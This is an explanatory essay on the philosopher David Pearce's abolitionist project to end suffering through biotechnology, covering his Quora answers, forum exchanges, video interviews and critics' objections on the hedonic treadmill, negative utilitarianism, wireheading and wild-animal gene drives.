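# David Pearce on Quora, in video interviews and on podcasts

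## What Pearce argues and why he argues it online

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel it. He first made the case in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he published online in 1995. According to the EA Forum's short biography, *David Pearce*, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, in 1998. Transhumanists want to use technology to move humans beyond their current biological limits. Pearce sums up their aims as superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness, and he works on the last of these. He is not a professional academic. Since the 2010s he has argued mostly by answering questions on websites such as Reddit and Quora, in video interviews and on podcasts.

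### The abolitionist project

Pearce's programme, which he calls the abolitionist project, aims to end suffering in humans and other animals by changing its biological basis, chiefly through genetics. His argument starts with evolution. Natural selection keeps traits that help genes spread, whether or not they are pleasant. Pain keeps an animal away from fire, and an animal that never stays satisfied for long goes on looking for food and mates. In Verchot and Pearce's *Abolitionist Bioethics* (2014), an interview for the environmental site Treehugger, Pearce said that discontent evolved because it served genes so well, and that neither social reform nor material plenty can overcome the hedonic treadmill.

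The hedonic treadmill is the tendency of a person's feelings to drift back to their usual level, called the hedonic set-point, after good or bad events. A pay rise, for example, cheers someone up for a few months and then becomes normal. Pearce still supports reform. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (Pearce, 2019), a written interview with the online outlet Sentience Research, he backed universal basic income and arms control, and called closing factory farms and slaughterhouses the most urgent task of all. But he argues that reform alone doesn't change the set-point, so every new generation starts from the same level.

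Set-points are partly genetic, and Pearce sees this as a way to change them. In *Reddit Postings*, Pearce (2012) told users that genes strongly influence the set-point, though environment also plays a big part. He asked which version of the COMT gene they would pick for a future child. One study links this gene to how rewarding people find daily life. Parents can already make a crude choice of this kind through preimplantation screening, in which a clinic tests several embryos and the parents select one. Pearce regards this as only a start, because it selects among gene combinations that sexual reproduction produces by chance. Germline editing, which changes DNA that the child will pass on to its own descendants, would go further.

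Wild animals would need a different approach. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an interview marking thirty years of the manifesto of the same name, Pearce and Joy (2025) rely heavily on gene drives. These are engineered stretches of DNA that nearly all offspring inherit, whereas an ordinary gene variant has a one-in-two chance of being passed on. A trait can therefore spread through a wild population even if it puts its carriers at a disadvantage. In 1995 Pearce knew of nothing like this and instead imagined tiny robots patrolling the oceans.

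The treadmill step in Pearce's argument is weaker than he makes it sound. The Substack writer reductholism, in *The hedonic treadmill and set point*, objects that Pearce treats as settled what researchers still dispute. Psychologists broadly agree that people adapt to events, but they have at least four rival theories of how. reductholism also separates two claims that Pearce tends to run together, the treadmill and the set-point, and points out that evidence against one need not count against the other. Pearce uses the treadmill to argue that better circumstances won't be enough. If people adapt only partly, good policy can raise well-being permanently, and genetics becomes one route among several. He uses the heritable set-point to argue that genetics would work at all, and without it his project has no genetic means of raising well-being.

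Even a strongly heritable set-point might be hard to move. On his own site, HedWeb (2026), Pearce named a dozen or so genes whose modification could make unpleasant experience less distressing. The obstacles he listed are large: mood depends on many genes, single genes have several functions, and effects vary with development and environment. A variant associated with somewhat better moods in a study is still far from the adjustable dial he often describes.

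He is gloomy about the timetable too. He told Joy that suffering will last at least several more centuries. Old genomes will persist unless prospective parents everywhere accept editing, and the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist behind the first gene-edited babies, stalled the field. Cultured meat is reaching shops slowly while factory farming spreads. By 2026 he was asking whether AI might cut the work to decades, and he linked to a *Nature* news report of 5 June on the first precise editing of human embryos. According to the report, the technique is far from ready for clinics, and Pearce thinks politics will cause longer delays than the science.

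### How a dip to +70 could still warn

Pearce proposes gradients of bliss, in which people still have ups and downs but always stay above hedonic zero, the neutral point between suffering and pleasure. He told Reddit users that constant, uniform bliss would bring intellectual stasis and put people at risk of injury and death.

In 2019 he put schematic numbers on the idea. People today range from -10 through 0 to +10. Their descendants might range from +70 to +100, and +70 would be their version of a dark night of the soul. He gave no rule for getting from one scale to the other, but the simplest is to stretch the old scale and lift it:

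new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling

This changes -10 to +70, 0 to +85 and +10 to +100. If a cook who feels mildly content, at +2, grabs a hot pan and drops to -8, she falls from +88 to +73 on the new scale. Her drop is now 15 points instead of 10, so if the drop is what makes her let go, she lets go at least as fast. The rule also never changes the order of two experiences, so she still avoids whatever she would have avoided in favour of something better.

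The comparison with feeling nothing does change. If dreamless sleep stays at zero, a person at -8 has a reason to prefer it, but a person at +73 does not. Pearce would count that as a gain. He argued on Reddit that people who love life have more motive to protect it, and that some people who kill themselves in despair might also destroy the world if they could.

The arithmetic shows only that the signal could survive. Whether a nervous system would heed a merely less delightful state as promptly as it heeds agony is an empirical matter, and Pearce's evidence is suggestive at best. He likes the example of lovemaking, which has peaks and dips and stays pleasant throughout. He also points to "hyperthymic" people, whose mood is high nearly all the time, and says that they tend to be unusually active and motivated. His favourite case is Jo Cameron, but she is an awkward witness. A headline that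 he reproduced in 2026 describes her as unable to feel pain or anxiety. That sounds like a missing signal, and the project needs a signal that has moved upward and kept working. (Wireheading, the direct and constant stimulation of the brain's reward centres, fails for a related reason: a signal that never varies carries no information.)

Pearce says the objection he hears most often, that nobody can have the sweet without the sour, is also the weakest. In Sosis and Pearce's *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher* (2022), he replied that some people live with chronic pain and lifelong depression. They don't need stretches of joy in order to suffer, so it is hard to see why joy should need stretches of suffering. This reply works against the claim that pleasure and pain must balance out, but it is less effective against the view that particular pains are worth having.

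In a Facebook exchange about grief that he preserved in *Raw Hedonism*, Pearce (2012) admitted that many people find it disturbing, even repugnant, that their death might cause only a dip in the wellbeing of those who love them. He asked in return whether anyone is entitled to demand that others suffer on their account, and how wanting loved ones to be distressed expresses love. These are good questions about what the dying may ask for. A mourner may instead object that a loss ought to feel like a loss, and Pearce can only reply that a fall in wellbeing from +95 to +70 would feel like one.

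He insists that all of this should be voluntary and that people who want to stay sad may do so. Recalibration, as he describes it, makes life feel better without changing a person's values or relationships. But it would most thoroughly change the genomes of wild animals and children not yet conceived, who cannot consent. Pearce's answer for the children is that every child is already an untested genetic experiment, so parents who choose to have one should improve its genetic odds.

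### Negative utilitarianism and the OFF button

Pearce's project rests on negative utilitarianism, an ethical view he partly wishes he could keep out of the conversation. It holds that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In the lexical form, reducing suffering always matters more, so happiness helps decide between two futures only if they contain equal suffering. Pearce told Joy that he is a lexical negative utilitarian and that he learned the label from Wikipedia. He would refuse any bargain in which a whole city's joy depends on one child's torment, as in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas.

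In both interviews, Pearce explained why a view concerned only with getting rid of suffering would still favor superhuman bliss, when mild contentment seems enough. He said that disappointment is itself a form of suffering, and a future better than anyone dared to hope for would disappoint nobody. Other things being equal, a negative utilitarian must reject any policy that sounds bleak or leaves someone even slightly let down.

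This explains why a negative utilitarian should promise bliss to people who long for it, but it no longer applies once the project succeeds, because creatures that cannot feel disappointment would not miss the bliss. At that point only the lexical tie-breaker favours +100 over +1. Pearce understates how much he relies on it. He mentioned the tie-breaker to Joy, but two sentences later he said that abolishing experience below hedonic zero is all that ethically matters, which would make the tie-breaker ethically irrelevant.

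Critics also attack the ranking itself. *Against negative utilitarianism*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the version in which only avoiding pain matters is trivially false, since preventing a pinprick is worth less than an astronomically large amount of happiness. The lexical form has the same problem, because it puts preventing the pinprick ahead of any amount of joy.

The best-known objection is that the view would favour painlessly ending all life, since no one would be left to suffer or be disappointed. Pearce raised it himself in the 2019 interview, imagining a critic who asks whether he would press an OFF button and set off a "vacuum phase transition", a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything cleanly. He avoided the question, suggesting that such hypotheticals have no true answer, asking whether his critics would press an ON button that created a second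 world as full of misery as this one, and saying he would defer to the Buddha. In 2022, however, he told Sosis that he would press the OFF button. He told Joy that non-existence would have been better than life with this much suffering in it, but that the world has no OFF switch and people must act accordingly.

So Pearce concedes the thought experiment and rejects the button only on practical grounds, because nobody can build one. The tie-breaker would protect a world that had already abolished suffering, since that world would contain no more suffering than an empty one and more joy. But by Pearce's own estimate, the centuries before then will hold an enormous amount of pain. The button would prevent all of it, and on a lexical ranking no later bliss can make up for it.

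Pearce counters that classical utilitarians, who weigh pleasure and pain equally, ought to want all reachable matter converted into whatever substance feels the most pleasure, which would end humanity just as surely. The objection is fair, but it shows only that his rivals have a similar problem.

A reader can reject the button and still support the abolition project, which is what Pearce would prefer. He told Joy that talk of negative utilitarianism distracts from abolition and may even harm it. The project can appeal to Buddhists and to classical utilitarians. He also likes to cite the World Health Organization, whose constitution defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". His own goal is less demanding, since he would keep the dips in well-being.

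### Why the web

Pearce said in 2019 that he had assumed his ideas were unpublishable until the web came along. He told Sosis that he wrote the manifesto in about six weeks, at first for analytic philosophers. Halfway through, he realised that the web would let him reach anybody, and he livened up the prose. He said he hadn't really tried a conventional publisher because he expected print to become irrelevant.

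Pearce therefore never tested his guess that the manifesto was unpublishable. His EA Forum biography lists a 2012 chapter in a Springer volume, which is some evidence against the guess. But he had a readership by then, and an editor in 1995 might well have turned him down. Publishing online brought him at least one important reader. Bostrom, then a postgraduate, found the manifesto and emailed some objections, and the two later founded their association. Publishing online also meant that no referee questioned him about the hedonic treadmill beforehand.

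His own index page, where Pearce links to 17 numbered archives under the heading "Data Liberation", preserves a good deal of what he has posted elsewhere. The main venues, with dates from those archives and from his interviews, are:

- 1995: his own website, HedWeb, with *The Hedonistic Imperative*.
- 2012 to 2014: Reddit, mostly in threads on transhumanism and the future.
- From 2012: Facebook, including a group named after the manifesto.
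- From 2015: Quora, with archived answers running to 2026.
- By 2022: Twitter, now X, which appears among the sources of HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2022), and a guest appearance on the Philosophy Forum.
- By 2025: Bluesky, which joins the others in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025).

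## The Quora answers

Pearce answers strangers' questions on Quora, a public question-and-answer website, about subjects from quantum physics to veganism. He then copies his answers to one very long page on HedWeb, where each has its own link. The page includes only the questions and objections he chose to answer.

His own copy matters because Quora keeps its pages out of the Wayback Machine, the main public archive of old web pages. Willison, in *Items tagged quora*, quotes the company's explanation that people may want to delete or anonymise an answer years later. If Quora closed, Pearce's replies would survive mainly because he copied them, but he can also revise those copies.

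### Hundreds of answers

Pearce appears to have written somewhat more than 500 Quora answers, though people sometimes credit him with thousands. In December 2019 an interviewer credited him with "more than 400 answers in Quora", and he didn't dispute the figure. In October 2024 he collected the answers in a book, *Why Does Anything Exist?* (Pearce, 2024), subtitled "and 500+ Answers to Other Mysteries". Both figures are round, and he may have left some answers out of the book. But it runs to 1,318 Kindle pages, and if he had written thousands of answers, he would have left out most of them.

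The archive has about 1.68 million characters, or roughly 270,000 words, mainly because the answers are long. They average a little over 500 words, though some are a couple of lines and a link and others are essays. In the first answer, Pearce (2015) summarises his whole philosophy in one paragraph and ends by saying he suspects he talks "as much nonsense as everyone else".

### Jordan Peterson and meaning

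One questioner asked how Pearce would respond to the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson, who holds that the answer to suffering is meaning. Pearce agrees that more meaning is good, because pain that seems pointless usually feels worse than pain with a purpose. But he objects that meaning helps too few of those who suffer and does not address the cause of their suffering.

Pearce starts with animals. Even if a factory-farmed pig could understand that her misery had a purpose, because diners prefer her flesh to a veggie burger, that would hardly justify her treatment, and a real pig cannot understand it anyway. He quotes Peterson as denying that animals have rights, so Peterson might dismiss this. But someone can deny animals rights and still think their pain is bad, and an answer to suffering that leaves out most of the sufferers is at best partial.

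Adults can find purpose, and Pearce grants that a life project offsets some everyday woes. But nobody advises a person with a migraine to look for more meaning. Even where the advice works, parents still pass the same disposition to suffer to their children, so he concludes that only genetics can address the cause. He has not shown, however, that circumstances matter as little as this conclusion requires, which is also the problem with his treadmill argument.

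He then reverses Peterson's claim, arguing that the happier people feel, the more meaningful they find their lives. He says that nobody reports being blissfully happy in a meaningless life, and that people in a manic state find significance everywhere while deeply depressed people find none. He concludes that if we look after happiness, meaning "will take care of itself".

Most of this evidence shows only that happiness and a sense of meaning go together. Meaning might produce the happiness, which is closer to Peterson's view, or good health and close friends might produce both. Mania is better evidence, because mood seems to rise without any improvement in the person's projects. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a question-and-answer thread on The Philosophy Forum, Pearce added that the happiest people are born that way and don't lack meaning. These cases make it unlikely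 that happiness always follows from meaning, but they don't isolate the effect of mood. Mania also brings energy and racing thoughts, and the genes behind a cheerful temperament might raise the sense of meaning independently of mood.

Mania is also an awkward example for him. He describes the manic sense of significance as indiscriminate, and nobody can use a feeling that attaches to everything to judge which projects are worth pursuing. Wireheading has the same problem. Pearce could reply that his gradients of bliss would come with gradients of meaning, so some things would still matter more than others. He would then need to show that the feeling of meaning corresponds to something beyond itself. He conceded on the forum that very happy people see the world through rose-tinted spectacles, and that researchers should study these people's biases exhaustively before anyone tries to build a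 society of them.

### The year 3000

Another Quora user asked what society would be like in a thousand years, "assuming the human race is doing well". Pearce replied with a numbered list, *24 Predictions for the Year 3000*. Some items are ordinary long-range guesses: people speak a common language called Globish, physicists have a theory of everything, and starships are on their way to other solar systems. Other items describe the goals of his own programme as already achieved. Everyone lives on gradients of superhuman bliss, factory farms are gone, and contraception has replaced predation, starvation and disease as the check on wild animal numbers.

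Pearce sometimes gives a reason to expect what he forecasts, as well as a reason to want it. He predicts that people won't escape completely into virtual paradises, because selection pressure continues in the physical world and someone has to survive there. He gives no mechanism in the list for the end of factory farming, though he told the forum that cultured meat would presumably bring it about. He forecasts worldwide bliss because he expects parents to choose genes for happier children once they can, a prediction about behaviour that could turn out to be wrong.

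Item 19, "historical amnesia", is the clearest case of a prediction that he does not simply endorse. By 3000, he writes, people understand suffering only by analogy, and negative utilitarianism, his own ethics, might look to them like a "depressive psychosis". In the 2019 interview he had warned against forgetting too early, imagining aliens who abolished suffering at home, forgot about it, and so never came to rescue the animals of Earth. He said humanity should remember suffering as long as there is the slightest chance of finding more of it within reach. The starships on his list are still travelling, so by that standard the people he describes may have forgotten too soon.

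Pearce opens his list of 24 predictions by saying that prophecies tend to reveal more about the prophet than about the future. *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?* (Pearce, 2012) made the same point and added that some predictions fulfil themselves, which gives a campaigner a good reason to write them. He attaches no probabilities to the 24 items and asks readers for theirs. Item 24, which he admits is "almost vacuous", is an unknown discovery that overturns everything else. He expects every reader to die before anyone can check the list, unless cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) works.

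Much of the optimism in Pearce's answer depends on the questioner's assumption that humanity is doing well. In the forum thread, where he posted alongside Pfhorrest and Olivier5 without that assumption, he was "not at all optimistic" that humanity would avoid nuclear war this century. He still doubted that suffering would exist a thousand years from now.

### Why he doesn't campaign for childlessness

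Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children, because life imposes suffering on someone who never agreed to it. The philosopher David Benatar defends the view in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Pearce calls himself a "soft" antinatalist. He would not choose to have children, and he thinks nobody can justify creating a pain-ridden life without consent. He rejects "hard" antinatalism, which offers childlessness as the solution to suffering.

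His reason is natural selection. People differ in how readily they accept antinatalism, and he assumes that some of the difference is genetic. Those who accept it have no children, so the next generation descends from people who rejected it and inherits more of their temperament. This makes later generations slightly harder to persuade. Pearce told the forum that this argument was fatal, and HedWeb includes posts from 2022 in which he repeats it.

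How much it matters depends on a number that he doesn't supply. Animal breeders estimate the effect of selection with a simple formula:

change per generation = heritability × (average of the parents − average of the whole population)

If openness to antinatalism is barely heritable, selection will barely reduce it, however few children antinatalists have. Ideas also spread by persuasion. In 2022 Pearce wondered whether the Buddha had some sense of the selection argument, since he didn't urge his followers to stay childless. But Buddhist monks and nuns are celibate, and their orders have lasted more than two thousand years by recruiting from lay families.

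The argument may also count against Pearce's own project. To support it, he linked to an article saying that religious people have more children than secular people. Elsewhere in the thread, he predicted that religious and "bioconservative" prejudice would delay gene editing. If birth rates will defeat antinatalism, they should also increase the number of families who refuse gene editing. He can reply that children in those families may come to disagree with their parents, but the same is true of children whose parents reject antinatalism.

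His narrower claim, that voluntary childlessness could end human suffering only if almost everyone took part, is easier to defend, because those who kept having children would repopulate the planet. Voluntary childlessness would also do nothing for wild animals. This doesn't show that an individual antinatalist achieves nothing, since a child who is never conceived never suffers.

### Why does anything exist?

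*Why does anything exist?* (Pearce, 2015), the answer that gave the 2024 book its title, has little to do with suffering. Pearce begins with a problem in the question. Asking why there is something rather than nothing requires an idea of nothing, but every candidate turns out to be something. A timeless void has properties, and a quantum vacuum obeys laws. Specifying any of these candidates takes information. As he reads physics, information can't be created or destroyed, which raises the question of where it came from. He suggests that it didn't come from anywhere, because the total information is zero.

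He explains this with the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which contains every possible book. In the story each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line and 25 symbols to choose from. To pick out one book, you have to settle 1,312,000 characters:

1,312,000 × log₂ 25 ≈ 6.1 million bits of information

The phrase "every possible book" is enough to describe the whole library. In Pearce's view, the complete collection therefore contains no information, and taking a book off the shelf creates some.

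He thinks reality resembles the complete collection. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality, so the collection stays complete. He adds that quantum possibilities can cancel. Physicists calculate the chance of an event by squaring the size of a number called its amplitude, and amplitudes can be negative. Suppose a particle's amplitude for reaching a certain spot is ½ through one slit in a screen and −½ through another. With only one slit open, the chance of it arriving there is ¼, but with both open the chance is (½ − ½)² = 0. Pearce applies this idea to the whole universe.

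The cancellation doesn't scale up as he needs it to. Two slits produce bright bands as well as dark ones, and the probabilities of the particle landing in each possible place still add up to one. Interference changes where the particle is likely to be but doesn't make it vanish.

The library is a better model, but its total information isn't quite zero either, because somebody has to fix the alphabet and the length of the books. The corresponding rule for the universe is quantum mechanics itself, and Pearce simply asserts that its central principle explains everything, "including itself". Even a total of exactly zero wouldn't explain why there is a complete library rather than an empty plot of land, since both would contain no information.

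In *Why Anything? Why This?*, published in the London Review of Books, Derek Parfit separated the question of why there is a universe at all from the question of why it is this one. Pearce has much more to offer on the second question than on the first, because if every outcome happens, there is no selection among outcomes to explain. The physicist Sean Carroll also accepts many worlds but draws a more cautious conclusion. In *Why Is There Something, Rather Than Nothing?* (2018), he argues that the universe may exist without anything outside it to create or sustain it, and that there may be no absolute answer to why it exists.

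Pearce lists some weak points in his solution. Quantum mechanics might fail for large objects, which would reintroduce information. The endless variety of conscious experience would also have to cancel out to zero somehow. In the 2015 version, he called this "a tough one" and his solution "highly speculative". The version in his own archive omits "a tough one" and "highly", though he cites no new evidence.

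Pearce ends with a critic's complaint that a theory that explains everything explains nothing, and replies, "yes, precisely". The joke is good, but it doesn't address the critic's worry that such a theory would fit any observation.

### Reposts, a book and a forum

That answer has also appeared in several other places. HedWeb hosts the same text on its own page, *The Riddle of Existence*. The Institute of Art and Ideas, a British organisation that stages philosophical debates, published it almost word for word under Pearce's byline as *The universe cancels itself out to zero*. The blog Qualia Computing reposted it, along with the year-3000 list. The Qualia Research Institute, a closely connected group that studies consciousness, made a podcast episode about the idea, *Why Does Anything Exist?*, and designed slides for the 24 predictions. This is evidence of enthusiasm in a small circle more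 than of wide influence, since by its own account Qualia Computing quotes Pearce far more than anyone else.

The whole archive also exists as a PDF and in Spanish. HedWeb (2024) offers the book as a PDF, an epub and a Kindle edition. It is a real book, unlike many titles advertised on Pearce's site, which exist only as covers. Pearce (2025) summed up the previous year as "One book and 1600 covers". A stored copy of the book's page on the review site Goodreads shows no ratings or reviews, but this is weak evidence of how many people have read the answers, since all of them are free online.

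Shawn, a member of The Philosophy Forum, contacted Pearce on Twitter, proposed him to the moderators as a guest, and pointed other members to his Quora page. When one member objected that Pearce had no university post or doctorate, another replied that Socrates wasn't a professional either. The invitation went ahead, and Pearce promised to answer questions for a week.

Pearce often replied to people by linking to his Quora answers. One page of his replies contains at least 19 of these links, on topics from boredom to whether plants can feel. On plant sentience, he wrote "It's a hoax" and linked to a Quora answer for the rest. Linking let him respond to many people and give them more detail than a forum post could hold, though he had written each linked answer for someone else's question.

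When members pressed him, Pearce wrote new replies, with mixed results. Michael asked whether there were any practical examples of Pearce's proposals or whether it was all theoretical, adding that past medical surprises don't prove this one is possible. Pearce named particular genes and said a "low pain" living world was technically feasible within decades. But he introduced his main proposals with "imagine if" five times, more or less conceding that nobody has tried them at scale.

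Olivier5 resisted the longest. He called transhumanism an outdated, 1990s way of imagining the future, and said he liked life as it was, "suffering included". He also told Pearce to leave cats alone. Pearce replied that he wouldn't personally be sad if the cat family died out peacefully, but most people would be aghast, so he proposed genetically altering cats to make them nonviolent.

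## Video interviews: Adam Ford and German television

Adam Ford is an Australian interviewer who runs Science, Technology and the Future, a website and video channel about emerging technology. He films long conversations with futurists, divides them by topic so viewers can skip to the part they want, and publishes transcripts of some. Pearce has less control over the questions in these interviews than on Quora, but Ford is not a hostile interviewer. Both men are listed by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Ford as a contributor and Pearce as a fellow. The IEET, a think tank that Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded in 2004, has reposted some of the videos.

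The main dates in the series are:

- 2012: a long interview in San Francisco on why and how to end suffering.
- March 2013: an interview on consciousness and mind, which IEET posted on the 6th.
- Late 2013: a conference in Melbourne.
- October 2014: an interview on existential risk, which IEET posted on the 5th.

Ford also filmed a discussion between Pearce and Hughes.

The early interviews quickly reached a few sympathetic groups. On 5 March, Adriano Mannino (2013) shared two sets of video interviews with the readers of a Swiss secular humanist group in *David Pearce über das Leid und Glück in der Welt*. He didn't name Ford, but one of his topic lists, which runs from the rights of unborn children to how to make biotech sound sexy, closely matches the San Francisco interview. Two days later, the Integral Options blog reposted the consciousness interview with the objection that the deepest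 learning often comes from suffering, so a life without it would bring no real growth in wisdom or compassion.

Pearce usually answers that people could learn from dips in well-being what they now learn from pain. This answer works better for learning from mistakes than for compassion, which seems to depend partly on knowing what suffering is like. In 2025 he pointed to MDMA (ecstasy), which makes many users both happy and affectionate, and imagined safe, long-acting versions or a genetic equivalent. People on MDMA can still care about others during a few hours of great happiness, but they have all suffered before, and nobody knows how much of their concern comes from that.

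### Wireheading

Mannino's list also includes whether hedonism is fake and whether Pearce's future would resemble *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps itself content with the drug soma. Critics who raise these worries often then bring up wireheading. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let them turn on the current by pressing a lever. Rats in such experiments pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, and some starved because they kept pressing it during the only hour of the day when they could eat.

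People understandably equate this with Pearce's programme. He thinks that how experience feels is ultimately what matters, and he wants to change feelings in the brain without waiting for circumstances to improve. An electrode does that more directly than a gene. Critics ask why anyone would bother with friends, work or children if the electrode works.

Pearce replies that uniform pleasure removes motivation and information. Someone who feels perfect whatever happens has no reason to eat or to leave a burning building. In *The Abolitionist Project*, a talk included in Mannino's reading list, he added that wireheads wouldn't want to raise children, so natural selection would select against wireheading. His gradients of bliss are meant to avoid these problems.

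Information theory makes one half of this reply exact. The amount that a person can learn about their situation from a feeling is:

information = uncertainty about the feeling − uncertainty about the feeling once the situation is known

Suppose a person faces four equally likely situations, and each produces a different feeling: +70, +80, +90 or +100. An observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about the feeling before knowing the situation and none afterwards, so the feeling carries 2 − 0 = 2 bits of information about the situation. A wirehead's feeling, fixed at +100, carries 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If a machine picks one of the four levels at random, the feeling carries 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Changes in feeling carry information only if they depend on events, which is why Pearce keeps calling his gradients "information-sensitive".

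So the programme isn't wireheading, and critics who say it is have missed something important. The part about motivation is weaker. The rats in the lever experiments were highly motivated, but only to press the lever. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and enjoying it, and that electrodes of this kind may have driven mostly the wanting. If that is right, the experiments produced something closer to addiction than to bliss. Pearce would also have two engineering problems, because a change that makes people feel better might leave their motivation too weak or direct it at the wrong things.

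It also matters who controls the set-point, since a person who inherits a high one can't raise it further at will. But Pearce told German viewers in 2025 that neuroscience could one day "engineer states of superhuman beauty on demand". Someone at +70 who can have +100 on demand has an obvious reason to take it and keep taking it. Selection against wireheads might remove the inclination over many generations, but it would do little for the first generation with this control.

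Pearce sometimes proposes a different replacement for pain, in which smart prostheses detect damage and respond to it. He cites machines as evidence that a system can signal damage without feeling pain. This proposal weakens his case for gradients, because if a device can pull a hand off a hot pan, the owner's mood doesn't have to dip, and uniform bliss becomes less dangerous. People would still need gradients for choices that no device makes for them.

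Pearce's own ethics gives him little reason to prefer gradients once the practical problems are solved. If machines fed and protected a population of contented wireheads indefinitely, nobody would suffer. A lexical negative utilitarian would then compare the happiness, and would prefer a constant +100 to a range of +70 to +100. Pearce can say that such a world would be fragile, or that its inhabitants would never help anyone outside it. Those are good objections, but they concern safety and unfinished work, and don't show that anything is wrong with wireheading as a way to live.

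### Extinction and second-rate utopias

The 2014 interview opens with the question of whether research on existential risks is important. Bostrom defines such risks to include both human extinction and anything that would permanently and drastically reduce what intelligent life from Earth could become. This definition helps explain the range of topics IEET lists for the interview, which include nanotechnology, violent video games, human extinction and sub-standard utopias like *Brave New World*. Such a utopia fits the second part of the definition because people who settled for soma would survive but might never discover anything better.

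Another topic was the Transhumanist Declaration, which names the reduction of existential risks and the relief of grave suffering as urgent priorities in the same sentence. Most transhumanists can easily support both, but this is harder for Pearce, who has said he would press a button that painlessly ended everything. His premises still give him an instrumental reason to keep humanity alive, because as far as anyone knows, only humans could end starvation and predation in the wild. If a pandemic killed every human and spared the other animals, their suffering might continue for hundreds of millions of years.

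This argument covers only some catastrophes. It counts against the ones that kill humans and leave other animals behind, and it has no force against one that sterilises the planet. It also depends on what the survivors would do. On a negative utilitarian's accounts, human survival is better than extinction if:

chance of relief × suffering relieved > chance of harm × suffering added

Humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them from factory farms, so the suffering they cause isn't small. Pearce is optimistic that they will also end suffering in the wild. In his 2025 replies he argued that most people are callous but not malicious, and even "weakly benevolent" when kindness requires no sacrifice. He doubts that humanity would choose to keep suffering in the wild once technology makes it easy to end. Someone who expects people to carry on farming animals, or to take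 wild nature with them to other planets, could accept all of Pearce's values and reach the opposite conclusion about extinction.

Pearce has since extended the argument beyond Earth, asking at a London conference in May 2025 what humanity would owe to animals on other planets, if there are any. He tentatively leans towards the view that life is extremely rare. If it is more common, he thinks biological humans almost certainly couldn't travel far enough to help, and that only AI from Earth might. Humans would then have to survive long enough to build such an AI and give it the right goal, but might not need to survive after that.

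Hughes shares much of this outlook, including an interest in Buddhism, but in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he grounds full rights in personhood, which requires self-awareness. A great ape might qualify, and a fish probably wouldn't. Pearce starts from the capacity to suffer, and compares pigs to small children. The difference matters most for wild animals, because the great majority of those that might suffer would fail a test of self-awareness. It also matters for machines, since Hughes would count a self-aware computer as a person, while Pearce doubts that a digital computer could have a unified mind.

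They also give politics different priority. Hughes wants democratic governments to regulate enhancement and make it available to everyone, and he treats equal access as part of the goal. Pearce supports political reform but puts genetics first. These positions are compatible unless money is short, in which case a government would have to choose between extending existing treatments to the poor and funding the research Pearce wants.

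### The panda objection

In 2025 Pearce argued his case on *Precht*, a talk programme on the German public broadcaster ZDF in which the philosopher and bestselling author Richard David Precht spends 45 minutes with a single guest. It airs six times a year, on Sundays, according to the production company's page, interscience film's *Precht*. After the programme's first ten years, Arens wrote in *Gespräche, die nach Erkenntnis streben* that every intellectually and politically interested person in Germany now knew of Precht. Arens was a senior editor at ZDF and had reason to praise the programme, but its audience was certainly broader than Ford's.

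The announcement reproduced on HedWeb gives the subject as "Transhumanism: life without suffering" and the time as 23:45 on 24 August 2025. ZDF dubbed Pearce into German, and he links to the English original.

Precht's most memorable objection, as Pearce reports it, was to herbivorisation, the proposal to alter predators so that they no longer eat other animals. Precht suggested that former carnivores might become as uninterested in sex as giant pandas. Pearce called the objection novel and regretted not having the chance to discuss animal aphrodisiacs.

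The panda is a better example than the joke suggests, because evolution has already herbivorised it. Its ancestors ate meat, and it still has a carnivore's short gut, which digests less than a fifth of the bamboo it eats. It therefore eats for much of the day and saves energy the rest of the time. A female can conceive on only a few days a year, but the plant diet isn't necessarily the cause, since wild pandas breed more readily than captive ones and plenty of herbivores breed fast. The panda does show that a change of diet brings changes in digestion, energy and behaviour. A cat would need even more help to live on plants, because it can't make several nutrients that it now gets from meat.

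Low fertility might suit Pearce, who already wants to limit births. He gave the talk *Paradise-Engineering, Reprogramming the Biosphere* at the Mormon Transhumanist Association in March 2020. His hosts there linked his work to Isaiah's peaceable kingdom, in which the lion eats straw like the ox. They also described his proposals as ecologically literate, which is a harder standard to meet because it requires explaining what would happen to the number of prey animals if predators stopped eating them.

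### Contraception for deer

Pearce accepts the basic ecological objection, and told the German viewers that removing or herbivorising predators "in isolation" would cause a population explosion among herbivores and more suffering than before. He would therefore combine herbivorisation with fertility control, using gene drives and immunocontraception (vaccines that make an animal's immune system block conception). Wildlife managers already give such vaccines to wild horses in the United States and elephants in South Africa.

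A made-up herd shows how much contraception the plan needs. Suppose that 1,000 deer produce 300 surviving fawns a year, predators kill 200 deer, and 100 die of other causes. The herd stays the same size. Without predators it grows by 20 per cent a year, and if the food held out it would reach:

1,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6,200 deer after ten years

To prevent this, births have to fall by two-thirds, from 300 to 100. If the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of pregnancies, managers have to keep about 74 per cent of the females vaccinated (0.667 ÷ 0.9), revaccinating them as the effect wears off. The herd also now shares its plants with the former predators, so the sustainable number of deer may be lower than 1,000.

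Gene drives would avoid the endless injections, but they work one generation at a time. If 1 per cent of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive that does no harm to its carriers, the share still without it after *n* generations is:

0.99^(2ⁿ)

After nine generations this is about 0.6 per cent. Nine generations might take less than a year for mosquitoes, but more than two centuries for elephants. A real drive would be slower. If it reduced fertility, animals that happened to resist it would have more young, as would animals whose immune systems don't respond to the vaccine. Pearce uses this kind of reasoning against antinatalism. With contraception, unlike antinatalism, managers can change the vaccine or release a new drive when the old one fails, but they would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

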